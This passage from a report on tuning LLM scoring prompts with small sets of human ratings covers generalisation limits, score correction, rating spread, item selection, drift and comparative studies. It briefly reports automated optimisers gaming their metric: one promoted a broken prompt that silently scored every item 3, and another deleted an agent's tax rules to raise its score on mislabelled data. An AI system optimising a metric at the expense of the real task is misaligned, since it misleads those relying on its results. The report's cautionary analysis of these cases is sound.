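The penalty for prompt p, ln(1/P(p)), replaces ln M. The two are equal if all M prompts on a list have the same probability. The limit covers every possible prompt at once, so it remains valid however the optimiser searches.

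*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to prompts. It used CLIP, a model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class. A simple search built these texts one token at a time, always adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training photographs. A language model, LLaMA-7B, supplied the probabilities.

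On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, the error was 2.3% on the 50,000 training photographs and 2.8% on the test photographs. The PAC-Bayes upper limit on the true error was 6.3%, and the limit that counts all prompts equally was 12.8%. For prompts written by hand on the much larger ImageNet, the test error was 25.6% and the PAC-Bayes limit was 31.9%. These limits are unusually tight for this kind of theory.

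With fewer photographs, the texts overfitted and the limits became loose. With 20 photographs per class, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.0% in training to 13.8% in testing, with a limit of 63.4%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 15.6% to 36.7%, with a limit of 63.7%. Even these sets contained 200 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100, many more than the number of essays the teachers have.

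### A hate-speech prompt tuned on a few hundred comments

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to make the limits useful for smaller sets. They used 150 to 300 labelled online comments to tune a prompt for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. To reduce the penalty on sensible prompts, they first gave the language model a short description of the task, which made prompts about hate speech more probable. The optimiser then either maximised accuracy or minimised the PAC-Bayes limit.

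| Prompt | Text the language model saw first | Cost | Training error | Test error | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | Task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 149.7% |
| Tuned for accuracy: a 30-word definition | Task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163.0% |
| Tuned for the limit: "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
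| Tuned for the limit: "Is this hate speech?" | Task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Tuned for the limit: "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Text learned from earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The prompt tuned for accuracy looks like a clear case of overfitting. It had by far the lowest training error, but its test error was only 0.4 points below that of the handwritten prompt. The training results overstated its gain by 8.4 points. (In another run, the handwritten prompt's training error was 20%, which would make the overstatement 10.9 points.)

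The prompts tuned for the limit with some text to guide the language model did best on the test comments. Madras and colleagues suggest that penalising improbable prompts may reduce overfitting, but they note that the test errors all have overlapping confidence intervals.

The best limit was 0.468, for a prompt whose measured test error was 0.112. Madras and colleagues write that a limit this loose is probably not useful on its own. They used a formula that becomes tighter when the training error is low:

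true error ≤ r + √(2rc) + 2c, with c = [cost + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Here r is the training error, and δ was set to 0.10. The published limits match a version of the formula with c instead of 2c at the end. As printed, the formula gives 0.61 for the best prompt, while the sharper inequality behind it gives 0.37, which is still more than three times the measured error.

The limit holds only if the text that guides the language model does not depend on the ratings used to compute the limit. A task description written beforehand meets this condition. The learned text in the last row came from prompts found by an earlier tuning run, so its limit holds only if that run used other comments. In the paper's theorem, only the items left over after choosing the text count, so a small set has to be split again.

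### What the limits explain

These limits help explain why prompt tuning can work even though there are so many possible prompts. A short prompt in ordinary language has little room to store answers, so if it does well on thousands of items, it has probably captured something general. Akinwande and colleagues tested this by giving some training photographs random labels. Five-token prompts could not fit the random labels, and training and test accuracy fell together as the share of random labels rose.

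A scoring prompt can be hundreds of times longer than that and can contain whole essays with their ratings. The theory accounts for this by adding to the penalty for each unusual detail. In the hate-speech study, the 30-word definition had a penalty of about 2.8 per word. Suppose the teachers show the language model their seed prompt first, so that repeating it adds almost no penalty, and the optimiser adds only the 14-word rule that caps the scores of essays based on a survey of classmates. At the same rate, the rule's penalty would be about 39. With 30 essays, the limit on inflation would be nearly 90 points, and reducing it to 10 would take about 2,600 essays.

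A held-out test gives a far tighter limit from far fewer ratings. If the question "Is this hate speech?" had an error of 11.2% on 160 comments not used in tuning, the formula for a single prompt would put its true error below 19.7%, at the same 90% confidence. The PAC-Bayes limit needs no held-out items, but with a few hundred ratings or fewer, that advantage does not outweigh its looseness.

Even a tight limit would apply only to new items from the same population as the rated ones. It would also assume that the human ratings are correct and that the scoring model did not see the rated items in training, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check for CLIP. The limit would cover a prompt's agreement with the ratings, but the teachers may care more about how much it improves on the seed prompt.

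### Why QWK needs separate treatment

The formulas above apply to exact agreement because it is an average in which each essay counts as 1 or 0, independently of the others. They also work for mean absolute error if scaled to its wider range. On a 1-to-5 scale, an error can be as large as 4 points, so with 30 essays the limit for one prompt is 4 × 0.22, or about 0.9 points.

Changing one essay's rating changes how much every other disagreement counts toward QWK, so QWK is not an average over essays and none of the limits above can be applied to it directly. The teachers could compute a limit for exact agreement and report QWK beside it, but that limit would not apply to QWK.

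Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can handle measures that are not averages. For QWK, such a method would estimate how often each of the 25 combinations of human rating and machine score occurs. Thirty essays average barely more than one per combination, so the interval would depend heavily on what the teachers assumed beforehand.

### Correcting the scores and leaving the prompt alone

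The teachers could also use their ratings to adjust the scorer's output. If it usually marks half a point too high, they can subtract half a point. The simplest general correction is a straight line:

corrected score = α + β × machine score

Here α shifts all the scores up or down and β stretches or compresses them. Fitting only two numbers limits overfitting. By a standard result for regression, a line fitted to 30 ratings should have a squared error about 15% larger on new essays than on the essays used to fit it. With 100 ratings, the difference is about 4%.

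In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) compared a linear correction of the judge's scores with a flexible neural network. Without correction, the judge's mean absolute error was 0.738 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Correction | MAE with 100 labels | MAE with 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

Extra labels did not improve the linear correction, and Morandi estimates that it stops improving after about 30 to 50 labels. The network kept improving, and Morandi estimates that it needs roughly ten times as many. But the reference scores came from GPT-4, not from people, and Morandi made the "judge" by distorting those scores with a formula that was mostly a straight line plus noise, so a linear correction was bound to work well.

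Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, provide better evidence. They kept the scoring prompts fixed and compared many corrections on five sets of five-point human ratings. Their preferred method adjusts machine scores to match the distribution of human ratings. For example, if 40% of machine scores are 3 or lower and 40% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a machine score of 3 becomes a 2. The method raised median exact agreement from about 42% to 55% and reduced median MAE from about 0.77 to 0.53.

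Most of the benefit came from relatively few labels. When Subasic and colleagues stopped after 200 labels, the error was typically about the same as with all the available data. With 100 labels, it was about 2% higher. For methods fitted in a single step, ten times as much data reduced the error by only 4.3%. The exception was a dataset with a different rubric for every item, where no correction worked well.

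Neither approach makes the scorer better at telling good essays from bad. In Subasic and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between machine and human scores was the same before and after correction. If the scorer gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 2, a correction can't distinguish that essay from those that deserve a 4, but changing the prompt might.

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a correction can achieve little when the original scores are poor. A language model rated users' satisfaction with 250 conversations on a scale of 1 to 4, and a small network, trained on 741 human ratings, adjusted its answers. The typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 0.86 to 0.80, only slightly better than the 0.82 that would come from giving every conversation the average rating. When the network also used the model's answers to eight more specific questions, such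 as whether the conversation was concise, the error fell to 0.40. This required far more labelling, because the human raters had to answer all nine questions for the training conversations.

Combining several scores also makes it easier to overfit. If three scorers each rate essays from 1 to 5, there are 125 possible combinations of scores, and 30 human ratings are too few to learn the right answer for each. Zhu and colleagues compared tables that store an answer for every combination with simpler ways of combining up to seven judges. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and clearly lower error in 11 of those. Tables did better on artificial data where the right answer depended on an interaction among six judges, but only once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

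If the teachers only want the average mark for the whole year, a method called prediction-powered inference can make better use of their ratings. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average machine score on all essays + average of (human rating − machine score) on the rated essays

The second term estimates and removes the scorer's bias, but the rated essays must be a random sample. Arawjo finds the method worthwhile when the squared correlation between machine and human scores is at least 0.4. At that level, each human rating is worth about one and a half, so 30 ratings would be as useful as 45 without the method. Below 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the scorer.

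Arawjo recommends this kind of correction even when agreement is high, particularly for comparisons between groups. In simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores produced false differences between groups most often when QWK was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a less accurate scorer's random errors hide small biases, while a more accurate scorer has fewer random errors, so its biases look like real differences.

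The teachers could both tune the prompt and correct its scores, but they should use different essays for each. Tuning may remove the scorer's errors on the 30 essays used for it but leave similar errors on new ones. A correction calculated from those same 30 essays would then be zero, even if the scorer still marked new essays half a point too high.

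## How the spread of ratings changes what a small set can show

The teachers learn less about a scoring prompt from 30 essays that nearly all deserve a 4 than from 30 essays that range from 1 to 5. Widely spread ratings and varied essays usually make a small set more useful, while disagreement among raters makes it less useful.

| Property of the set | Effect on tuning | Effect on measurement |
|---|---|---|
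| Ratings spread over the scale | The optimiser can correct errors only at score levels that the set contains | A wider spread raises QWK even if the scorer's errors stay the same |
| Variety among the essays | A rule that suits one topic or length is more likely to fail on another essay in the set | Agreement on one kind of essay may not hold for other kinds |
| Disagreement among raters | The optimiser writes rules to explain ratings that another teacher would not have given | Even an ideal scorer cannot match every rating |

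### The same errors with a different QWK

Suppose a scorer makes ten one-point errors on 30 essays, five too high and five too low. In an even set, the teachers gave each of the five scores to six essays. In a narrow set, they gave three threes, 24 fours and three fives. Each entry in the table shows how many essays the scorer marked too low, correctly and too high.

| Teachers' rating | Even set | Narrow set |
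|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 5 / 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 / 4 / 1 | none |
| 3 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 / 4 / 1 | 5 / 14 / 5 |
| 5 | 1 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |

Exact agreement is 67% in both sets, and MAE is 0.33. The mean squared difference D is also the same, at 10/30. What differs is E, the chance term in QWK = 1 − D/E, which depends only on the averages and spreads of the ratings h and the scores s:

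E = Var(h) + Var(s) + (mean of h − mean of s)²

The high and low errors cancel, so the last term is zero in both sets.

| | Even set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ratings | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Variance of the scores | 2.07 | 0.53 |
| E | 4.07 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| QWK | 0.92 | 0.55 |

If the teachers tuned on the even set and tested on the narrow one, QWK would fall by 0.37 without any overfitting. (If one of the ten errors fell on a three, one on a five and the rest on fours, QWK on the narrow set would be only 0.44.)

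Comparing the tuned prompt with the seed prompt does not remove this effect. If the seed prompt made 16 one-point errors on each set, eight in each direction, tuning would raise exact agreement by 20 percentage points on both sets, but it would raise QWK by about 0.04 on the even set and 0.12 on the narrow one. A difference between tuning and test sets in QWK, or in how much tuning raises it, may therefore reflect rating spread alone.

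Real ratings can have an even narrower spread. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal issues. On one question, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was −0.11, slightly worse than chance. On another, both gave every item a 5, which left QWK undefined. QWK was 0.74 for the quality of the legal language, where the ratings varied more.

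### Rare scores and the pull of the middle

A random sample of essays usually contains few very good or very bad ones. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, drew 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by US students that human raters scored from 1 to 6. Only 62 of the essays scored 5, and ten scored 6. A random sample of 30 from these essays would contain 11 threes and two fives on average, and about three times in four it would contain no sixes.

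If no essay in the selection set is rated 6, a prompt that never awards a 6 isn't penalised for it. The rewriting model has no example of what earns a 6, and it can add a rule that caps strong essays at 5 without reducing agreement with the ratings. A single essay rated 6 helps only a little, because the optimiser can't separate what makes an essay excellent from what is peculiar to that one.

Scorers most need correcting at these rare levels. Rangel and Davalos gave the same untuned scoring prompt to 18 open-weight models, and 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people rated 6, and 2.15 to essays that people rated 1. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that GPT-5's scores on a clinical drawing test were also shifted towards the middle of the scale, even though they came within one point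 of the human score about as often as those of the best models trained for the task.

The middle of the scale is a safe guess when the measure is exact agreement or MAE. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, a scorer that gave every essay a 3 would match the human score on 37% of essays and come within one point on 85%. The weakest of the 18 models matched on 36% and came within one point on 82%. An optimiser can therefore lower MAE by adding an instruction such as "reserve the highest and lowest scores for exceptional essays", even if the scorer becomes no better at recognising quality.

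Tuning for QWK has the opposite risk, because more widely spread scores increase E. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 people answered two vaccine questions. Changes to the prompt raised weighted kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons. In eight of those 23, mean squared error also rose, so the improvement came from more widely spread predictions rather than smaller errors.

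Rangel and Davalos saw a similar trade-off when they tried to correct the best model's scores. They chose new boundaries between score levels to maximise QWK on 100 rated essays. On the remaining essays, the share of fives and sixes that received a 5 or 6 rose from 9% to 53%. But errors of two points or more rose from 7% of all essays to 20%, and QWK fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Rangel and Davalos point out that whole-number scores leave few places to put a boundary. A hundred essays would also contain only about seven fives and sixes for setting the upper boundaries.

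Rated examples may be a better remedy. *MADRAG* (2026) compares several ways of scoring essays with language models, and example essays with known scores improved scoring at the extremes the most. Dividing the work among several models without such examples helped little and made scoring worse on one set of essays.

### A broken prompt that won with a default score of 3

Wahi describes a case in which a prompt with no rubric won because scores near the middle had an advantage. In an early version of the code-scoring system, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no standard to apply, the scorer wrote ordinary prose without the expected ratings. The program reading its output hit an error each time and silently filled in a 3 for every quality.

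The original scorer had been giving 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings. MAE fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program promoted the broken prompt, and the mistake was caught only when a person checked.

QWK would have exposed this prompt, since a constant 3 scores 0, and so would a count of unreadable answers. Rangel and Davalos leave such answers out of their agreement figures and report how many there were. An optimiser needs a stricter rule, because if it ignored unreadable answers, it could improve a prompt's score by making the scorer fail on difficult essays. Treating every unreadable answer as an error prevents both problems.

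### Topic and length

Agreement also depends on which essays are in the set. The median QWK of Rangel and Davalos's 18 models ranged from 0.38 on essays about driverless cars to 0.58 on essays about car-free cities. The models also gave less weight to length than the human raters did, typically scoring the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human ratings and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them.

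If the selection set were mostly short essays, the scorer would appear too lenient, and an optimiser might add stricter rules. If the set were mostly long essays, the optimiser might make the rules more lenient. Either change could improve agreement with the human ratings on the selection set but reduce it on a more typical mix of essays.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, tried to make small selection sets more varied. Their method groups items by meaning, picks a varied selection, and replaces redundant items as the model's results come in. On general language tasks, it improved results by at least 1.6% to 3.1% over the best alternative, and their stability by at least 50%. The gain in stability may be more useful for a small set.

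### Balanced, proportional or uncertain items

Researchers disagree about which items belong in a small rated set. Some include equal numbers of items at each score level, some keep the levels in their natural proportions, and others choose items that the scorer rates with low confidence.

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from training a model's weights. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, found that their scorer gave far too many 4s, and that 56% of its training records were scored 4. After they removed some of the records scored 4, MAE fell from 1.068 to 0.908. A prompt optimiser doesn't train on every record like this, so the effect on a scoring prompt could be smaller. A prompt whose worked examples all have the same score might still bias the scorer towards that score.

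Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, argue for natural proportions. If human raters are strict, low scores will be common, and examples in the same proportions should teach the scorer to be strict too. Their method, distribution-preserving few-shot sampling, chooses eight rated items to put in the prompt:

1. It draws items at random from each score level in proportion to how common that level is, with at least one per level.
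2. It repeats the draw to make ten candidate groups.
3. The scorer marks every group without seeing the ratings, and the method keeps the group with the lowest agreement, on the theory that those examples have the most to teach.

(The published pseudocode allows at most one item per level, which is probably a misprint.) The minimum of one per level has a large effect with so few examples. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, only 1% of the essays have a score of six, but the method would choose one of them among its eight examples. In practice, the method is a compromise between proportional and balanced sampling.

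Jang and Silavong tested the method on four sets of 100 to 1,250 items from J.P. Morgan Chase. They used five-fold cross-validation, so every item was tested with a prompt tuned on other items. The method raised agreement with human ratings by 56% on average over the untuned prompt, and by 64% when an optimiser also rewrote the instructions. Existing optimisers that changed both instructions and examples raised agreement by 36%.

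Some of those percentage gains start from very low values. One correlation rose from 0.045 to 0.261, a gain of 480%. With DSPy as the underlying software, average agreement over the 11 measures (a mix of correlations and F1 scores) was 0.39 for the untuned prompt, 0.44 with DSPy's own instructions and examples, 0.49 with the new examples alone, and 0.52 with the new examples and rewritten instructions.

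The study doesn't show that natural proportions caused the improvement, because it didn't include a balanced group of examples for comparison. The new method also used eight human-rated examples, while the existing optimisers used four human-rated examples and four generated by a language model.

Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with no ratings and choose which items people should rate in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*. In each round, the scorer scores the unrated items several times, at different randomness settings and with five rewordings of the text. The method favours items whose scores vary most and spreads its choices over five clusters of similar texts. People rate the chosen items, and a language model revises the prompt using all the ratings so far.

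Zhen and colleagues tested their way of choosing which items to rate on summaries of news articles and on the replies of a health-coaching assistant, averaging results over five runs. After five of 15 rounds, with 16% of the training items rated, the scorer's squared error was about as low as it was with other selection methods after 32% to 50% of the items had been rated. In later rounds the error sometimes rose again, whichever selection method they used. They attribute this to overfitting and recommend stopping early. However, their curves show error on the test items, so using them to choose a stopping point would mean tuning on the test set.

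Choosing uncertain items can also miss errors that the scorer makes consistently. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, at least two-thirds of the models were off by two points or more on the same 36 essays, and 64% of those essays had a human score of 5 or 6. If a scorer reliably gives such an essay a 4, its scores won't vary, so the method is unlikely to select that essay for human rating.

The three ways of choosing essays serve different purposes, so the teachers can use more than one. They could look for essays at every score level to use in writing the prompt and keep a random sample for the final test.

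### Reweighting a balanced set

A balanced set gives rare scores more influence than they have in the whole pile. To estimate agreement for the pile, the teachers can calculate it separately at each score level and weight the results:

agreement = Σ wₖ × aₖ

Here aₖ is the exact agreement on essays that the teachers rated k, and wₖ is the share of all essays that deserve that rating. The table uses the even set from the earlier example and an assumed natural mix of scores.

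| Rating | Share of all essays | Matches in the even set | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 of 6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 of 6 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 2 of 6 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 of 6 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 10% | 5 of 6 | 8.3 |

Weighting lowers the total from 67% to 56% because the scorer is worst at essays rated three, which are the most common in the pile. Applying the same weights to the squared errors and variances lowers QWK from 0.92 to 0.82.

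Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because six essays rated 3 now determine 40% of the result. The standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with 9 for 30 essays drawn at random. Optimisers that average a score for each item, as GEPA does, can use the same weights during tuning.

The teachers don't know an essay's rating until they have rated it. They could group the pile by the seed prompt's scores and draw equal numbers from each group, but they must then weight each group by its share of the pile, not by the share of each human rating. More generally, each essay's weight is 1 divided by its chance of being chosen. If the teachers always take the most uncertain essays, the others have no chance of being chosen, so no weighting can turn agreement on the chosen essays into an estimate for the whole pile.

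### When the mix of scores changes after tuning

Even a representative set becomes less representative when the incoming texts change. Kleinkop and colleagues call the resulting loss of agreement judge drift, and it can happen even if the model and prompt stay the same. They ran scorers on streams of 500 turns from e-commerce conversations and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. An optimiser revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

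The table shows the percentage by which the tuned prompts reduced MAE compared with the untuned one. A negative number means the tuned prompt was worse. The scorer was GPT-5.4-nano, and each figure is the median of three streams of one type.

| What the optimiser changed | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | After one retuning (266–417) | After another (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
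| Rubric | 55 | −78 | −106 | 36 |
| Instructions, with GEPA | 46 | −9 | −10 | 27 |
| Instructions with GEPA, then examples | 57 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| Examples only | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

Rubric tuning more than halved the error before the shift. Just after the shift, the tuned rubric's error was 78% higher than the untuned prompt's, and after the next retuning it was more than twice the untuned prompt's. A held-out set drawn from the first 214 turns would not have revealed this weakness.

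The choice of selection set may explain why the first retuning didn't help. At each retuning, the optimiser wrote prompts from the newest turns, then chose among those prompts using the turns it had written from in the previous round. So after turn 265, it was choosing prompts using turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. This can't be the whole explanation, because GEPA combined with examples improved after the same retuning.

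A change in the mix doesn't always reduce the tuned rubric's advantage. On another type of stream, the advantage grew from 1% to 27% after the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues say the losses are consistent with prompts having become specialised to the earlier scores, but do not claim to have shown that overfitting caused the losses.

On one type of stream, retuning whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 points reduced MAE over the whole stream from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 with rubric tuning. This required an immediate human rating for every turn, which the teachers could not provide, but they could still rate a few random essays from each new assignment, especially if their students' writing has improved since the original 30 essays.

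### Ratings on which the teachers disagree

Suppose one teacher rated all 30 essays, and 20% of those ratings are a point above or below what the staff would decide after discussion. A scorer that always gave the staff's score would match 24 of the 30 ratings, the same number the teachers' winning prompt matched. A prompt that matched 28 would probably be reproducing some of the teacher's mistakes.

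A scorer can match a person's ratings more often than two people match each other. If two teachers each made such mistakes independently, they would agree on only 66% of essays, while the ideal scorer would match either of them on 80%.

Slips in the ratings are especially harmful in tuning because the optimiser works from disagreements between the scorer and the teacher. Suppose the scorer gives the considered score on 72% of essays and its errors are unrelated to the teacher's. It will match about 60% of the ratings, as the seed prompt did, and disagree on 12 of the 30 essays. In about four of those 12, the scorer is right and the rating is wrong. The second model cannot distinguish these from the scorer's errors and may write a rule to explain each one.

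Wahi reports a case in which a data fault caused a contract to be labelled acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. An AI agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, but the evaluation counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the agent's rules about tax, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the job.

Even people who rate the same items for research often disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* examines ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change. On every criterion, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus. For nearly half of the commit messages, the six raters' scores spanned at least two points on a scale of 0 to 4.

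The paper's fairer comparison measures how well each human rater matches the median of the others. By this standard, the best LLM judge from each of the three original studies did worse than the human raters overall. A simpler comparison can make a judge look better than people because it compares the judge with the median of several ratings, but compares people with one another's individual ratings, which are noisier.

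Using the median of several ratings per essay also helps with tuning. If three teachers each independently misrated 20% of essays, too high as often as too low, the median would be wrong on only about 6%. Using the same 90 ratings to cover 90 different essays once each would reduce the expected excess of the top-scoring of 20 equally good prompts from 11 points to about 6, but 20% of the ratings given to the optimiser would still be wrong.

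If the teachers collect second ratings only for essays on which the scorer disagrees with the first, in-sample agreement rises even if the scorer is no better, because a new rating can turn a disagreement into a match but nobody rechecks the matches. The teachers can avoid this by re-rating a random selection of essays without seeing the scorer's scores.

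## Whether tuned scorers beat untuned ones on new items

Tuned scoring prompts usually agree better with people on new items than the prompts they started from did. But many of the large gains occur because the starting prompt was poor. The gain over a good hand-written prompt is much smaller, and sometimes there is none.

Two studies of student writing add to the evidence already mentioned. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scored short answers to ten test questions. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored essays and short answers.

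| Study | Texts and scorer | Ratings for writing / selecting / testing | Test result, starting prompt → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | ASAP essays; five models | 100 / 100 / 179 | QWK 0.17–0.33 → 0.41–0.48 |
| Harada and colleagues | TOEFL11 essays; five models | 100 / 100 / 1,100 | QWK 0.57–0.59 → 0.56–0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | Short answers; Qwen3.5-9B | Per question: about 300–700 / 195–270 / 260–360 | Average QWK 0.42–0.45 → 0.57–0.62 |
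| Pu and colleagues | ASAP 2.0 essays; gpt-5-mini | 400 / 1,650 / 2,596 | Exact agreement 18.2% → 46.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | Summaries, dialogue, descriptions, stories; GPT-4o-mini | Half of each dataset for tuning, half for testing | Average rank correlation 0.43 → 0.54 |
| *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* | Answers from a drug-discovery assistant; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 / none / 10 | Alignment 0.80 → 0.86 |

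Ranges in the last column cover different starting prompts. The main results lack confidence intervals for the gains. Most of the studies report standard deviations over repeated runs, which show how much a result varies on the same test items but not how much it would vary on different items.

### Essays and short answers

Harada and colleagues' loop helped four of five models on ASAP but only two of five on TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English. They also compared three starting rubrics.

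| Starting rubric | ASAP QWK, before → after | TOEFL11 QWK, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Official rubric for human raters | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Simplified official rubric | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

If QWK is treated as a correlation, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.09 at most on 179 essays and 0.03 on 1,100. The gains from the one-sentence rubric on both collections and from the official rubric on ASAP are therefore probably real. The gain from the simplified rubric on ASAP and the two small losses on TOEFL11 could be chance.

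Wang and colleagues tuned the instruction that the scorer follows to write a rubric. In each round, the scorer wrote a rubric and marked about 100 answers with it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then read the errors and added rules to the instruction. The rules could not mention the content of the question, which guards against copying details from the rated answers. They kept a new instruction only if it raised QWK on the selection set.

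They started from three instructions of different lengths for each of the ten questions. Of the 30 tuned versions, 27 had a higher test QWK than the instruction they started from, with a median gain of 31%. But the starting instructions were weak, as their results averaged over the ten questions show.

| Rubric given to the scorer | Average test QWK |
|---|---|
| Written from the untuned instruction (short / medium / long) | 0.45 / 0.42 / 0.43 |
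| None | 0.49 |
| Written by experts for human raters | 0.55 |
| Written from the tuned instruction (short / medium / long) | 0.62 / 0.60 / 0.57 |

The untuned instructions produced rubrics that were worse than no rubric, so part of the 31% only made up for that. Against the expert rubrics, a tougher comparison, tuned rubrics did better in 21 of 30 cases, with a median gain of 7.7%. Their average lead was 0.07 for the short starting instruction, 0.05 for the medium one and 0.03 for the long one. If the ten questions are treated as a sample from a wider range, each lead has a standard error of about 0.025, and only the 0.07 lead is clearly larger than chance would produce.

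The scorer did better without the expert rubrics on four questions, so they were not always a good baseline. Wang and colleagues repeated the tuning on three questions with three different splits of the data. Tuned rubrics raised QWK from 0.30 to between 0.43 and 0.46 where the expert rubric worked badly, but only came close to the expert rubric where it already worked well, with a QWK of 0.79.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a tuned rubric had the highest QWK on nine of the ten questions. That comparison favours tuning because it sets the best of three tuned rubrics, chosen by test score, against a single expert rubric.

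### A score boundary that moved too far

On the fourth question, tuning made two of the three rubrics worse. Scorers of this question must judge how critical a stance the student takes, which is a matter of degree. The medium starting instruction was for the model to list the key elements of a good answer and match them to score levels, and tuning tightened the definitions of those elements.

| Error | Before tuning | After tuning |
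|---|---|---|
| Human gave 0, scorer gave 1 | 51 | 9 |
| Human gave 1, scorer gave 0 | 11 | 82 |

The new rubric fixed most of the lenient scores but gave no credit for partial understanding that human raters had rewarded. Errors at this boundary rose from 62 to 91, and test QWK fell from 0.525 to 0.480. A separate selection set of around 200 answers or more did not prevent this mistake. The changes must have raised QWK on that set, since the optimiser could not have accepted them otherwise.

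The way the optimiser learns may have encouraged it. The model that revises the instruction receives only the answers that the scorer got wrong. If about five of these were scored too leniently for every one scored too strictly, as the 51 and 11 suggest, stricter rules are the obvious fix. The model doesn't receive the answers that correctly got a 1 and would lose it under a stricter rule.

The teachers could run into the same problem. Suppose their seed prompt gives a 4 to six essays that deserve a 3, and correctly gives a 4 to eight others. A new rule that a 4 requires two separate pieces of evidence might correct five of the six and wrongly lower three of the eight. The number of correct scores on the 30 essays would then rise by two. If the next batch has 20 essays that deserve a 4 and only six that deserve a 3 but get a 4, the same rule would correct about five scores and wrongly lower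 about seven or eight.

For each boundary between scores, Pu and colleagues' method separately measures the share of wrong decisions that an edit corrects and the share of right decisions that it spoils. These effects also depend on what the rubric already contains. In one of their examples, the same edit corrected 41 answers and spoiled 10 when added after one earlier edit, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when added after a different one.

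### A baseline worse than a constant guess

Pu and colleagues report one of the largest gains, on essay scoring. With gpt-5-mini as the scorer, exact agreement on 2,596 test essays rose from 18.2% to 46.7%, and QWK rose from 0.14 to 0.45. Sampling error on that many essays is about one percentage point, too small to explain the difference between the two prompts.

The baseline in this comparison was weak. People gave 954 of the test essays a 3, so a scorer that always answered 3 would have matched the human score on 37% of them, twice as many as gpt-5-mini matched with the original rubric. On essays from the same collection, the weakest of Rangel and Davalos's untuned scorers matched 36%, and the best had a QWK of about 0.58, above the 0.45 that gpt-5-mini reached after tuning.

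The short answers raise the same doubt. With the original rubric, Llama-3.1-8B matched 2% of the human scores and gpt-5-mini matched 8%, though random guessing on the four-score scale would match 25%. Results this low suggest that the scorers misunderstood the scale or that a program misread their output. The question appears to be the first of the ten that Wang and colleagues used. There, a 9-billion-parameter model with no rubric had a QWK of 0.70, while the best tuned scorer in Pu and colleagues' study reached 0.22.

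It is also unclear how agreement rose by 28 points. The method tries at most one edit in each of five rounds, and it accepts an edit only if the confidence bound on the share of targeted errors corrected is at least 80%. The edits it selected on the essays corrected 16% on average, so few can have passed.

The untuned scorers did better on a third dataset, of teachers' written answers to five questions. Tuning raised exact agreement from 55% to 65% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 68% to 74% with QwQ-32B, and from 73% to 81% with gpt-5-mini. The test set has only 139 answers, so gpt-5-mini's gain is about 11 answers. If one rubric is right and the other wrong on 20% of answers, the standard error of that gain is 3.8 points, about half the gain itself.

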